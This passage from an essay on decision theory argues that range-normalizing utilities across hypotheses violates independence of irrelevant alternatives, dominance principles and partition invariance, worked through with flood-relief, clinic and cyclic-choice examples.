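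*Statistical normalization methods* replies that normalization need not be a claim about how much is really at stake. It could describe how theories actually compare, though the paper's authors disagree about whether equal say bears on that comparison. It could supply a scale where none exists. Or it could deliberately depart from the true comparison to limit the influence of theories that treat almost every decision as momentous, just as we might scale down a "utility monster" whose intense preferences would otherwise override everyone else's. Only the last purpose applies to an agent with one utility function. The relief agency already has a scale, and it knows that a northern flood puts twice as many lives within its reach as a southern one. It could still normalize to guard against fanaticism, because it doesn't trust calculations that multiply a tiny credence by an enormous stake.

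A guard of that kind doesn't require equal ranges, because it justifies shrinking very large ranges but not stretching small ones. The agency could scale ranges above 1,000 lives down to 1,000 and leave the rest unchanged. An improbable hypothesis could then add at most its credence times 1,000 lives to an option's total, however much was at stake. The village below the volcano would still evacuate, since a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth 10 lives, and the fuel for the longer road north would count for no more than the fuel is worth.

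## Can an option nobody would choose change the decision?

The range of a hypothesis depends on the worst option on the menu as well as the best, even if the agent has no intention of taking the worst one. Suppose the relief agency could also open a dam upstream. In a northern flood the extra water would kill 9,800 people, and in a southern flood opening the dam would make no difference. Truck south is better than the dam under both hypotheses. Truck north is better under one and equal under the other. Nobody at the agency would choose the dam. With utility in hundreds of lives, the menu is now:

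| | Flood in the north (credence 0.6) | Flood in the south (credence 0.4) | Expected utility | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck north | 2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Truck south | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.988 |
| Open the dam | −98 | 0 | −58.8 | 0 |

The northern range has grown from 2 to 2 − (−98) = 100. A truck sent south still saves nobody in a northern flood, but it is no longer the worst option there. It is now 98% of the way from the dam to truck north, so it scores 0.98 under that hypothesis. Its total is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.988, against 0.6 for truck north. The rule therefore sends the truck south, which saves 80 fewer people in expectation than sending it north, even though adding the dam as an option doesn't change what either truck option would achieve.

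The north's effective weight, its credence divided by its range, is now 0.6 / 100 = 0.006, while the south's is still 0.4. The north's share of the total is 0.006 / 0.406, or about 1.5%, down from 43%. The agency still forecasts a 60% chance of a northern flood, but it acts as if that flood were a remote possibility.

A much less lethal dam would have the same effect. If opening it would kill d hundred people in a northern flood, the northern range is 2 + d, and truck south overtakes truck north when

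0.6 × d / (2 + d) + 0.4 > 0.6,

which is true whenever d is greater than 1. A dam that would kill 101 people is enough. A second useless option can then reverse the decision again. Suppose the agency could also breach a levee, which would kill 4,900 people in a southern flood and do nothing in a northern one. The southern range rises from 1 to 50. Both ranges are now 50 times what they were at the start, the effective weights return to 0.43 and 0.57, and the truck goes north. Anyone who can add options to the agency's menu can take advantage of this.

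### Three principles called independence

The agency sends the truck south when the dam is an option and north when it isn't. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that removing an option the agent wouldn't choose should not change which of the remaining options it chooses. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss a version of this principle in *Moral Uncertainty* under the name Contraction Consistency.

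Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has an independence axiom too, but theirs is about lotteries. If you prefer a to b, you should also prefer a lottery that gives you a with probability t, and otherwise c, to a lottery that gives you b with probability t, and otherwise c. The rule satisfies this axiom as long as the menu and the partition stay fixed. Under each hypothesis, the lottery's utility is the weighted average of the utilities of a and c. Since every option is measured against the same worst utility and the same range, the scores average in the same way:

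N(t × a + (1 − t) × c) = t × N(a) + (1 − t) × N(c).

Replacing a with b changes only the first term on the right, so the lottery containing a ranks higher exactly when a does. This is expected because, on a fixed menu, the rule is expected utility with altered weights. For example, with the dam on the menu, a coin toss between truck south and the dam scores 0.494 and a coin toss between truck north and the dam scores 0.3, the same order as the trucks themselves. Adding these lotteries to the menu doesn't change the ranges, since a lottery is never better than its best prize or worse than its worst. But the dam can still change the decision even though the rule satisfies the axiom, because the axiom requires the agent to use its weights consistently only within a menu, and the weights change from one menu to the next.

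Arrow's condition, discussed earlier with relative utilitarianism, can be applied to hypotheses instead of people. It then requires that the agency's ranking of the two trucks depend only on which truck is better under each hypothesis. With only two options, the rule is a majority vote, so it satisfies the condition. Adding the dam makes the rule violate it, because the overall ranking of the trucks changes even though truck north is still better in a northern flood and truck south in a southern one.

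Expected utility also violates Arrow's condition. If truck north could save only fifty people instead of two hundred, it would remain the better truck in a northern flood, but its expected utility would fall from 1.2 to 0.3, below the 0.4 of truck south. Arrow's condition rules out considering third options, and it also rules out considering how much better one option is than another. An agency that can count lives has good reason to ignore the dam but no reason to ignore the number of lives. The rule should therefore be criticized for violating the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which expected utility satisfies, and not for violating Arrow's condition.

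Dhillon and Mertens accepted some dependence on other options to measure how strongly people prefer x to y. The agency doesn't need that dependence, because it can compare the trucks by counting the people each would save, and the dam doesn't change those counts.

### Inconsistent comparisons

Sepielli raised the same complaint about Lockhart's principle for moral theories, which makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available. He also objected that it assigns values inconsistently. It may treat the difference between two acts as equally large according to two theories in one situation, but as larger according to one of them in another situation. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, counts this among the principle's fatal drawbacks.

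The inconsistency in the flood example is that the menu changes how much a northern life counts relative to a southern one, even though nothing has happened to the people in either district. On the original menu, saving one hundred people adds 1/2 to an option's score in the northern hypothesis and 1 in the southern, so a northern life counts for half a southern life before the agency weights the scores by credence. Adding the dam to the menu reduces this to a hundredth, and adding the levee as well returns it to half.

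*Moral Uncertainty* defends methods like Lockhart's against the charge of inconsistency. They would be inconsistent if they were meant to measure how much is really at stake according to each theory, but they needn't be interpreted that way. If two theories have no common scale, there is no true comparison for the methods to contradict. The same reply applies to Sepielli's related complaint that normalizing within each situation makes it impossible for a decision to have higher stakes according to one theory than another, since no decision does if the theories are incomparable.

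The agency can't use this defence because its hypotheses do have a common measure, so it contradicts itself when its exchange rate moves from one half to one hundredth.

### Which discarded options matter?

Removing an unchosen option can affect the scores only if that option was the sole best or the sole worst under some hypothesis, because otherwise every range stays the same. Adding a duplicate of an existing option also leaves every range the same, but it can change what some rival rules recommend. One is the Borda rule, which scores an option under each theory by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. *Moral Uncertainty* gives a case where someone unsure about ethics can divert a runaway train, push a man in front of it or do nothing. The Borda rule recommends diverting the train, but if the switch can move left or right, with the same effect either way, the rule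 recommends doing nothing.

The dam does, because it alone is the worst option in a northern flood. Economists have known about this problem for as long as they have known about the zero-one rule. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) recount in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" in 1951 because of it. They want to measure how far an outcome falls short of the best a society could do, and they object that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or deleting dominated alternatives. An alternative is dominated if some other alternative, or a lottery over several, is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The dam is an example if we replace people with hypotheses.

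Gonczarowski and Segev propose six axioms for such a measure, and the only one that rules out relative utilitarianism is their version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It applies when we remove some alternatives but leave each person's best alternative and worst undominated alternative exactly as good as before, and it requires the gaps in value between the remaining alternatives to stay the same. Removing the dam meets this condition, since the dam is dominated, yet it changes the gap between the trucks under relative utilitarianism. If we drop the word "undominated" from the axiom, relative utilitarianism satisfies it, because removing the dam changes the worst alternative and the axiom no longer applies.

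This matters in practice because the agent has to decide which dominated options to list, and some terrible option is almost always available. The agency could send the truck into a crowd or cut the telephone lines, and listing either option would widen the range of utilities under at least one hypothesis. Gonczarowski and Segev note that some earlier theories of social choice required the analyst to include a universally worst alternative, such as "all the members of the society die", and that Dhillon and Mertens assumed a set of alternatives wide enough to contain each person's best and worst. A relief agency that follows the rule needs a similar convention, and its choice of convention can change where it sends the truck.

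Gonczarowski and Segev solve this by measuring each person's range over the Pareto frontier, which consists of the undominated alternatives and lotteries. This would remove the dam from the agency's calculation and restore the ranges to 2 and 1, so the agency would send the truck north.

The problem remains even if the unchosen option is undominated. In another case from *Moral Uncertainty*, a manager called Jason is choosing among three candidates for a sales job: a single mother with no other prospects, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young man from a poor background who has other offers. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them mother, graduate, young man; 30% in a view that considers only qualifications and ranks them graduate, young man, mother; and 40% in a view that considers the benefit to society and ranks them young man, mother, graduate.

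The book uses the case against the Borda rule. Range normalization gives the same results if each theory's second choice is halfway in value between the other two. The young man scores 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55, the mother 0.5 and the graduate 0.45, so Jason should hire the young man. If the mother then withdraws, the graduate beats the young man by 0.6 to 0.4, so Jason should hire the graduate instead, even though he was not going to hire the mother. No candidate is dominated, since each is best according to one of the theories. The ranges over the Pareto frontier are therefore the ordinary ranges, and Gonczarowski and Segev's method would produce the same switch.

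### Choices that go round in a circle

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that the trouble isn't special to the range. Any method that normalizes narrowly, by any statistical measure of spread, can recommend B over A, C over B and A over C. Their proof uses three moral theories, but we can just as well read them as three worlds. Let the worlds be equally likely, and let the options have these utilities:

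| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If only A and B are available, B is better in worlds 1 and 3, and A is better in world 2. With two options, the spread within a world depends only on the gap between their utilities, so normalizing by the range, the variance or the average difference makes that gap the same size in every world. Every narrow method therefore reduces to a vote, which B wins with a credence of two thirds. If only B and C are available, C wins by the same margin because it is better in worlds 1 and 2. If only A and C are available, A wins because it is better in worlds 2 and 3.

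If the utilities in the table share a unit, all three options have an expected utility of 1, so an expected utility maximizer would be indifferent in each of the three choices. B is better than A by 1 in two worlds and worse by 2 in the third, so the gains and losses cancel. Voting gives each of the two small gains the same weight as the large loss, and the same error occurs in the other two pairs.

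An agent with these cyclic choices must violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, whichever option it picks from the full menu. If it picks A, removing C makes it switch to B. If it picks B, removing A makes it switch to C. If it picks C, removing B makes it switch to A. The original proof uses credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which avoid the tie on the full menu. Every world has a range of 2 on that menu, so the rule agrees with expected utility and picks C, with a score of 0.55 against 0.5 for B and 0.45 for A. Without B, the rule picks A over C by 0.6 to 0.4, although C still has the higher expected utility.

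Philosophers dispute whether an exploiter can turn the cycle into a money pump. *Moral Uncertainty* cites work by Arif Ahmed to argue that agents with cyclic preferences are not vulnerable. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that a minimal form of reasoning backwards from the last choice defeats Ahmed's defence.

Broad normalization prevents the cycle because the scale no longer changes with the menu. The version that *Statistical normalization methods* favours sets a theory's scale by its expected range across the menus the agent might face. The paper treats the cycles as a reason to reject narrow methods, though perhaps not a decisive one. It gives more weight to the fact that broad methods allow a decision to have higher stakes on one theory than on another.

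Under broad normalization, removing the dam from a particular menu no longer changes the agency's decision, but only because the dam already influences every decision. Suppose the agency faces two menus, one with the dam and one without, and the dam is available a tenth of the time. The expected northern range is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8, and the southern range is always 1. On this scale truck north has a weighted value of 0.6 × 2 / 11.8, or about 0.10, and truck south has 0.4. The truck therefore goes south every time, including the nine times in ten when nobody can open the dam. The same happens whenever the dam is available more than about 1% of the time.

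### Is the independence principle itself sound?

All this counts against the rule only if an unchosen option should make no difference to the decision. Amartya Sen offers an apparent counterexample. A dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket and it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one and left the other. Her behaviour is sensible, even though the apple she would have left changes her choice between an apple and nothing.

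The usual reply is that she isn't choosing between the same options in both cases. Taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one, so the second apple changes the value of taking the first. *Statistical normalization methods* acknowledges that on many moral views, an option's choiceworthiness depends on what else the agent could have done. A critic may worry that redescribing the options could excuse any violation of the principle. To prevent this, the new description must identify a difference that the agent has some reason to care about, such as rudeness.

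The dam makes no such difference. Truck north saves two hundred people in a northern flood and nobody in a southern one, whether or not the dam is an option. If the dam did affect the value of sending a truck, perhaps because the agency would be blamed for leaving it shut, the trucks' utilities would change, and their expected utilities would reflect that too. The rule's recommendation changes even though every utility in the trucks' rows stays the same.

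A menu can also carry information. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa describe a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who orders salmon instead of steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that the kitchen also serves snails and frogs' legs. He wants neither, but he infers that a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a good steak. His credences have changed, and expected utility allows his choice to change with them. The agency might likewise learn from an engineer's remark about the dam that the northern reservoir is nearly full. This would raise the probability of a northern flood above 60%, which is a reason to send the truck north, whereas the wider range pushes the decision south.

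*Moral Uncertainty* considers two other grounds for the principle, the risk of money pumps and the risk of tactical voting, and finds neither compelling. Theories can't vote tactically because they can't misreport their rankings. If Jason misreported the virtue theory's ranking by putting the graduate first, the graduate would get the job instead of the young man, whom the theory ranks last, but Jason would deceive only himself. The book tentatively prefers narrow methods, partly because nobody can say where an option falls among all possible options, though it grants that one could reasonably reject them for violating the principle.

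The agency has a simpler reason than either of these for wanting independence. It has to decide which truck journey would save more people in expectation, and the harm it could do by opening the dam doesn't affect which journey that is.

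## Does the rule ever choose something worse?

An agent whose decision depends on a dam it would never open behaves strangely, but each of its decisions might still be defensible on its own. Choosing an option that is worse than another by a standard the agent accepts would be harder to defend. Dominance principles forbid such choices, but they differ in what they count as worse. The rule satisfies the most basic of them, which compares options world by world within a single choice. It violates principles based on the chances of good results, on several choices taken together, or on what the agent's value systems would agree to beforehand.

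### Worse in every world

One option statewise dominates another if it is at least as good in every hypothesis and better in some hypothesis with positive credence. Truck south dominates the dam in this sense, and an agent that follows the rule never picks a dominated option. Suppose that a dominates b. When the rule is written in terms of effective weights, the difference between their scores is

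N(a) − N(b) = W × Σ q(h) × [u(a, h) − u(b, h)].

No term in the sum is negative, because a is never worse than b. At least one term is positive, because a is better than b in some hypothesis with positive credence. The range in that hypothesis is therefore greater than zero, and so is the effective weight, which is proportional to credence divided by range. Therefore N(a) is greater than N(b), and the agent doesn't choose b.

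The proof uses nothing about the ranges except that they are positive, so it would also work if the agent divided by another positive measure of spread. But it requires both options to have the same weights, because otherwise we couldn't combine the two utilities in each hypothesis into a single difference.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, give an example in which the weights differ from option to option. They study artificial agents that adjust their credences in moral theories to suit the situation, and test the agents' choices against the weak Pareto principle, which says that if every theory ranks one action above another, the agent should too. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital during a military blockade can save either the left room, which holds scarce insulin, or the right room, where a patient lies unconscious. The robot has 0.6 credence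 in act utilitarianism, which evaluates each action by its consequences, and 0.4 in a two-level theory, which follows moral rules where they exist and calculates consequences where they don't. Both theories favour saving the left room.

The robot has little computing power, so its calculations of consequences are unreliable. Whenever evaluating an action under a theory requires such a calculation, the robot multiplies its credence in that theory by 0.1 for that action, then rescales the credences to sum to 1. Both theories require calculation for the left room, so rescaling returns the credences to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, the robot can apply the two-level theory's rule about saving lives, so only its credence in act utilitarianism falls.

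| | Left room: value | Left room: weight | Right room: value | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes right, even though going right is the worse choice under both theories. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under any aggregation method that meets two conditions. The method must be responsive enough to the weights, as ordinary averaging is, and the adjustments must be able to produce every possible combination of weights, including combinations that assign different weights to different actions.

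Range normalization doesn't meet the second condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the proof above establishes the opposite result. Its weights change from menu to menu, but every option on a given menu gets the same weights, so it can't produce a combination like the robot's. If the robot used one set of weights for both rooms, the left room would lead by exactly 1 whatever the weights were, because each theory puts it 1 ahead.

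Szabo and Modgil don't regard the violation as a fault and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which one group does better than another in every category but worse overall. In the textbook case, women applying to the University of California, Berkeley, do better than men in each department but have a lower overall admission rate because more of them apply to departments that reject most applicants. The comparison is imperfect because admission rates have a real zero and the values of a moral theory may not. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level theory's values leaves its preferences unchanged and makes them 1 and 0, the same as act utilitarianism's. The left room then totals 1 and the right room 0, whatever their weights. The choice of zero point can decide the outcome unless all the options share the same weights.

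### Worse chances of everything

Stochastic dominance compares only the chances of each result, regardless of which world produces it. Truck north has a 60% chance of saving two hundred people, and truck south has a 40% chance of saving one hundred. Each otherwise saves no one. When the dam is also an option, the rule sends the truck south, even though truck north has the better chance of saving at least one hundred people and the only chance of saving two hundred.

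Risk aversion can't justify the agency's choice, even if saving a second hundred people adds less value than saving the first. Let v be any function that gives more value to more lives, with v(0) = 0. Truck north is then worth 0.6 × v(2) and truck south 0.4 × v(1), and the first is always larger because both of its factors are larger.

Nor is the problem confined to close calls. Let the credence in a northern flood be 0.99. Truck south overtakes truck north when

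0.99 × d / (2 + d) + 0.01 > 0.99,

where d is the number of people, in hundreds, whom the dam would kill in a northern flood. That happens whenever d is above 196. If opening the dam would kill 20,000 people, the agency gives up a 99% chance of saving two hundred people for a 1% chance of saving one hundred.

Removing silly options from the menu doesn't cure this. Gonczarowski and Segev's proposal to measure ranges only over undominated options would deal with the dam, but the rule can violate stochastic dominance when there are just two options and neither dominates the other world by world. Take the three options from the cycle in the previous section, with their utilities in three equally likely worlds:

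A = (0, 2, 1), B = (1, 0, 2), C = (2, 1, 0).

Each of them offers a one-third chance of each of 0, 1 and 2, so an agent that cares only about how much value it gets has no reason to prefer one over another. Subtracting 0.1 from B in every world makes it (0.9, −0.1, 1.9), which A stochastically dominates. But the reduced B is still better than A in worlds 1 and 3, so when these are the only two options, the rule picks B by two thirds to one third.

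How much this matters depends on whether the hypotheses have a common unit. If they are moral theories that nobody can compare, it makes no sense to ask whether an act worth 2 on one theory is better than an act worth 1 on another. Stochastic dominance then can't compare chances across theories, and someone who normalizes theories needn't worry about violating it. The relief agency has a common unit, so it can say that a 60% chance of saving two hundred people is better than a 40% chance of saving one hundred without knowing anything else about the two journeys.

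The agency might answer that it cares about more than the number of lives. Perhaps it has neglected the south for years and owes the people there a turn. That could be a good reason to send the truck south, but then the agency should include the debt in the utility of sending it there, which could remove the stochastic dominance. The debt would also be a reason to send the truck south when there was no dam.

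### A series of choices that ends in a sure loss

The rule respects statewise dominance within a menu because it uses the same weights for every option. The weights can change when the menu does, and someone can exploit this by offering a series of choices.

Suppose an agent has A and can exchange it for B. B is better in worlds 1 and 3, so the agent accepts. It can then exchange B for C, which is better in worlds 1 and 2, so it accepts again. Finally, it can exchange C for A, but with A's value reduced by 0.1 in every world. A is then worth (−0.1, 1.9, 0.9), which is still better than C in worlds 2 and 3, so the agent accepts. It now has A again, but is worse off by 0.1 in every world than when it started.

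This is a money pump, and the agent would have paid more. Each exchange gains it 1 in two of the three worlds, so it will accept any charge below 1 per exchange and can pay almost 3 over a full circle of three exchanges. Since A is worth at most 2, the agent could end up below zero in every world, which is worse than the worst result A, B or C could have given it.

In each exchange, the rule gives the least weight to the one world where the exchange does harm, which is world 2 in the first, world 3 in the second and world 1 in the third. Fixed weights would prevent this cycle, because the changes in the agent's weighted total would have to sum to zero over the three exchanges. If two of the exchanges looked like gains, the third would look like a loss.

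Lockhart's principle for moral theories has the same weakness. Sepielli objects that it can lead to dominated courses of action, and Tarsney traces the problem to the principle's inconsistent comparisons between theories. As a result, the principle can require an agent to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory in which she has any credence. The objection applies only to courses of action, because no single choice that the principle recommends is dominated by another option on the same menu.

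### Can the agent plan its way out?

The agent in the example considers each offer as if it were the last. A natural defence of the rule is that a sensible agent would look ahead.

Suppose the agent knows that all three offers are coming and reasons backwards from the last. It expects to exchange C for the reduced A, so accepting C means ending up with the reduced A. B is better than the reduced A in worlds 1 and 3, so the agent would keep B. It therefore accepts the first offer and makes no further trades. B gives it the same chances as A did, without the reduction.

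This defence requires the agent to know what offers are coming, and it fails if the offers come in a different order. Gustafsson cites a money pump that he and Wlodek Rabinowicz designed to exploit agents with foresight, and a similar one works against the rule. The agent can take A now at a cost of 0.1, or wait. If it waits, it can take C or wait again. If it waits a second time, it can choose either B or A for free.

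The agent again reasons backwards. In the last choice it would take B over A, so the middle choice is effectively between C and B, and it would take C. The first choice is therefore between the reduced A and C, and it takes the reduced A, which is better than C in worlds 2 and 3. It could have had the full A by waiting twice, but it gives up 0.1 because it correctly predicts that it wouldn't choose A in the last choice.

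A more promising defence is to commit to a plan. The agent lists the possible plans at the start, applies the rule once to the whole list, and carries out the winning plan even if the rule later recommends something else. Philosophers call this resolute choice. In the example, the plans score about 0.47 (ending in the reduced A), 0.50 (C), 0.51 (B) and 0.52 (A), so the agent waits twice and takes A. An agent that commits this way never chooses a plan that is worse than another in every world, because the plans form a single menu, and on a single menu the rule respects statewise dominance.

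But when the agent reaches the last choice, it has to take A, although the rule now favours B by two thirds to one third. It has to do so because the reduced A and C, which were once available, affected the scores. Gustafsson argues that this violates decision-tree separability, a plausible principle on which the right choice doesn't depend on options that are no longer feasible. He also sees no reason why later choices should depend on when the agent happened to make its plan. If it had made the plan one step later, the scores might have been different.

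Foresight can be useless even without a cycle. Gustafsson's main case concerns someone who has credence one half in each of two moral theories and is about to learn of a new argument favouring one of them. We can turn this into a case about floods. A flood is equally likely to hit the northern or the southern district, and an agency is waiting for an official warning, which names the right district 60% of the time. The agency may send its truck only into the district named. The truck will save five hundred people if the warning is right and one hundred if it is wrong. The agency can also keep the truck at a central depot, from which it will save four hundred people wherever the flood is.

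Once the warning arrives there are two options, and sending the truck is the better one with probability 0.6. The rule therefore sends the truck, whichever district the warning names. If the flood is in the north, this policy saves 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 100 = 340 people in expectation, and it saves the same number if the flood is in the south. Keeping the truck at the depot saves 400 in either case, so the rule's policy is worse in expectation under every hypothesis. The agency can calculate this before the warning arrives, but looking ahead doesn't help because it has no later choices to plan for.

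In Gustafsson's version, the new argument raises the agent's credence in the favoured theory from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε. According to each theory, the plan that the rule requires has an expected value of 3 + 4ε and the opposite plan has a value of 4, so the rule requires the worse plan whenever ε is below 1/4. The news also determines which options the agent has, which may seem artificial, so Gustafsson adds a more complicated case in which a separate random event determines the options. In that case, the values according to each theory are 5 + 3ε for the required plan and 6 for the opposite plan, so the rule requires the worse plan whenever ε is below 1/3.

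Committing to a policy before the warning helps. If the agency applies the rule to its four possible policies at that point, always keeping the truck at the depot scores 0.67, sending it for only one district's warnings scores 0.5 (for either district), and always sending it scores 0.33. But after a northern warning, the agency would then keep the truck at the depot partly because of what it could have done after a southern one.

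Gustafsson thinks that every method which avoids comparing theories faces this dilemma. Without comparisons, we can say only that the two theories disagree about the choice after the news and that one is slightly more credible. The agent then seems to have no alternative but to follow the more credible theory, and doing so each time produces the inferior plan. The agent can avoid this only by letting options that are no longer available influence the choice. This partly defends people who normalize moral theories, since rivals who also avoid comparisons have the same problem.

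The agency can't use that defence either. Gustafsson points out that maximizing expected value avoids both problems as long as the exchange rates between theories stay fixed, even if they are arbitrary. If the agency always counts lives equally, it keeps the truck at the depot after either warning, since 400 is more than 340, and it doesn't need to commit to anything.

Broad normalization also keeps the rates fixed, but it requires choosing which options set the scale. If every possible option counts, some theories have no finite range. Total utilitarianism, for example, has no best possible option, because one more happy person would always make things better. A scale based only on the choices the agent expects to face is well defined, but an agent that revised it whenever its expectations changed would be changing its exchange rates again.

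### Worse according to every value system

The money pump harms an agent with a single scale of value. The rule can also fail an agent that is unsure what is valuable, and this failure doesn't depend on any comparison between its value systems.

Suppose an agent has credence one half in each of two value systems, T and E. Independently, it thinks the universe is equally likely to be large or small, and it will find out which before it acts. In either universe it has three options: t, which T ranks highest; e, which E ranks highest; and z, which both rank lowest.

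| | t | e | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large universe, values according to T | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |
| Large universe, values according to E | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Small universe, values according to T | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Small universe, values according to E | 6 | 10 | 0 |

The agent normalizes each value system separately in each universe. In the large universe, t scores 1 under T and 0.4 under E (average 0.7), while e scores 0.6 and 1 (average 0.8), so the agent picks e. In the small universe, t scores 1 and 0.6 (average 0.8), while e scores 0.4 and 1 (average 0.7), so the agent picks t.

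We can compare this policy with its reverse, which picks t in the large universe and e in the small one, by working out what both are worth under each value system before the agent learns the size of the universe.

| | Expected value according to T | Expected value according to E |
|---|---|---|
| The rule: e if large, t if small | 300.5 | 3.5 |
| The reverse: t if large, e if small | 500.2 | 5.2 |

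The reverse policy is better according to both T and E. Like Tom and Eve's trade, it accepts small losses where little is at stake in return for much larger gains where more is. Compared with the rule's policy, it is 0.6 worse in the small universe and 400 better in the large one according to T, and 0.6 worse in the large universe and 4 better in the small one according to E.

The agent refuses the trade because normalization removes the difference in T's stakes between the two universes, which is what makes the trade worthwhile. After rescaling, switching from e to t in the large universe gains 0.4 according to T and loses 0.6 according to E. Switching from t to e in the small universe loses 0.6 according to T and gains 0.4 according to E, so each half of the trade looks like a net loss. T's gain of 400 in the large universe counts for less than its loss of 0.6 in the small one, although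 both amounts are in T's own units.

Separate normalization made the agent indifferent to Tom and Eve's deal, but here it makes the agent strictly prefer the arrangement that both value systems rank lower. This is consistent with the proof about statewise dominance, because neither policy dominates the other statewise. If we treat each combination of a value system and a universe as a separate hypothesis, the reverse policy is better in two of the four and worse in the other two. It is better only in expectation, averaging over the two universes within each value system.

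The agent would refuse the trade even if it had to choose its policy before learning the size of the universe. Every option is still possible in each universe, so the ranges don't change, and the policies score 0.8 and 0.7 as before. The rule therefore can't be defended by saying that a bargain made in ignorance shouldn't bind an agent that now knows the facts, even though choosing t in a large universe loses 0.6 according to E, with no offsetting gain in that universe. Committing in advance protected the agent from the money pump because it put all the plans in a single set of options, which fixed the weights. It doesn't help here, because the agent still uses different weights for the two universes.

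Normalizing each value system only once, over all the policies, would solve the problem. The best policy according to T has an expected value of 500.5, the best according to E has 5.5, and the worst according to either has 0. On those scales the reverse policy scores 0.97 and the rule's policy 0.62. More generally, an agent that gives each value system a single positive weight can never choose a policy that all of them rank below some alternative, for the same reason that the rule never chooses a statewise dominated option. But a single weight per system brings back the shift of influence between universes that Armstrong's separate normalization was meant to prevent. In this example, an agent that gives the two value systems equal ranges in each universe must reject a policy that is better according to both.

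## Does the choice depend on how the hypotheses are divided, or on what the agent learns?

The agent in the last example would have chosen the better policy if it had normalized each value system once instead of separately for each size of universe. The rule doesn't settle which the agent should do, because it takes the list of hypotheses as given. So two accurate lists can lead an agent with the same credences, values and options to opposite choices.

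### Why expected utility doesn't depend on the partition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an option's expected utility partition invariant if it comes out the same however we divide up the possibilities. To see why it does, suppose a hypothesis H covers two cases, h1 and h2. The utility of option a if H is true is the average of its utilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is given H:

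u(a, H) = [p(h1) × u(a, h1) + p(h2) × u(a, h2)] / p(H).

The expected utility formula multiplies this by p(H), which cancels the denominator. This leaves the two terms that h1 and h2 would have contributed as separate hypotheses, so the total is the same whether or not we split H.

David Lewis noticed that a careless averaging formula fails if we group worlds by how well things turn out. Suppose one hypothesis is that ten people survive and another is that nobody does. Every option is then worth ten lives under the first and none under the second, so all the options look equally good. To avoid this, the hypotheses have to be about things the choice doesn't influence, such as where a river will flood. The utility of an option under a hypothesis also has to reflect what the option would do if the hypothesis were true.

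The encyclopedia describes partition invariance as vital. Without it, different options could be best under different accurate descriptions of the same decision, and "too many acts have the same credential". Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that it is "not an optional virtue". Leonard Savage's formula for expected utility is reliable only in what he called grand worlds, where the hypotheses are so detailed that, together with the agent's choice, they settle everything the agent cares about. People actually make decisions in small worlds, where each hypothesis leaves a great deal open, so a theory can help them only if filling in the details wouldn't change its answer.

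Dividing by the range breaks the cancellation. While H is whole, it contributes

[p(h1) × u(a, h1) + p(h2) × u(a, h2)] / R(H)

to the weighted sum. After the split, the agent divides the first term by R(h1) and the second by R(h2). The sum stays the same if all three ranges are equal, but usually they aren't. R(H) can't be larger than the average of R(h1) and R(h2), weighted by their credences, and it is smaller unless some option is best in both cases and some option is worst in both. When h1 and h2 disagree about which option is best, merging them cancels some of the stakes. That shrinks the range, and a smaller range means a larger effective weight.

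### How splitting a hypothesis reverses a choice

Suppose a clinic is treating an outbreak and can afford only one of two drugs. It has credence 0.55 that the cause is a bacterium (H) and 0.45 that it is a virus (K). The bacterium comes in two equally likely strains, h1 and h2. The table shows how many lives each drug would save.

| | h1: first strain (credence 0.275) | h2: second strain (credence 0.275) | K: virus (credence 0.45) | Expected utility |
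|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug a | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Drug b | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2.65 |

If the clinic lists two hypotheses, bacterium (H) and virus (K), drug a does better under H, where it saves five people on average to drug b's four, and drug b does better under K. The clinic then chooses drug a by 0.55 to 0.45. If it lists the bacterium's two strains separately, drug a does better only under h1, while drug b does better under h2 and K, so the clinic chooses drug b by 0.725 to 0.275. The choice changes even though the clinic has learned nothing new and drug a still has the higher expected utility.

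With two hypotheses, both ranges are 1, so the effective weights equal the credences and the rule agrees with expected utility. With three, the ranges are 10, 8 and 1. The effective weight of the virus hypothesis rises from 45% to 88% because less is now at stake under it than under either of the others.

Splitting a hypothesis can affect the choice only if the options perform differently in the resulting cases. If the clinic divided the virus hypothesis by whether it is raining in the capital, both halves would have the same range as before and their credences would add up to the original 0.45, so the split would make no difference.

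In this respect it does better than the Laplace rule, under which an agent with no credences treats all the hypotheses on its list as equally likely. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example in which one option is worth 8 and 2 in two states and another is worth 1 and 7. The Laplace rule favours the first option, which averages 5 against the second's 4. If we split the second state into two duplicates, the averages become 4 and 5, so the rule favours the second option.

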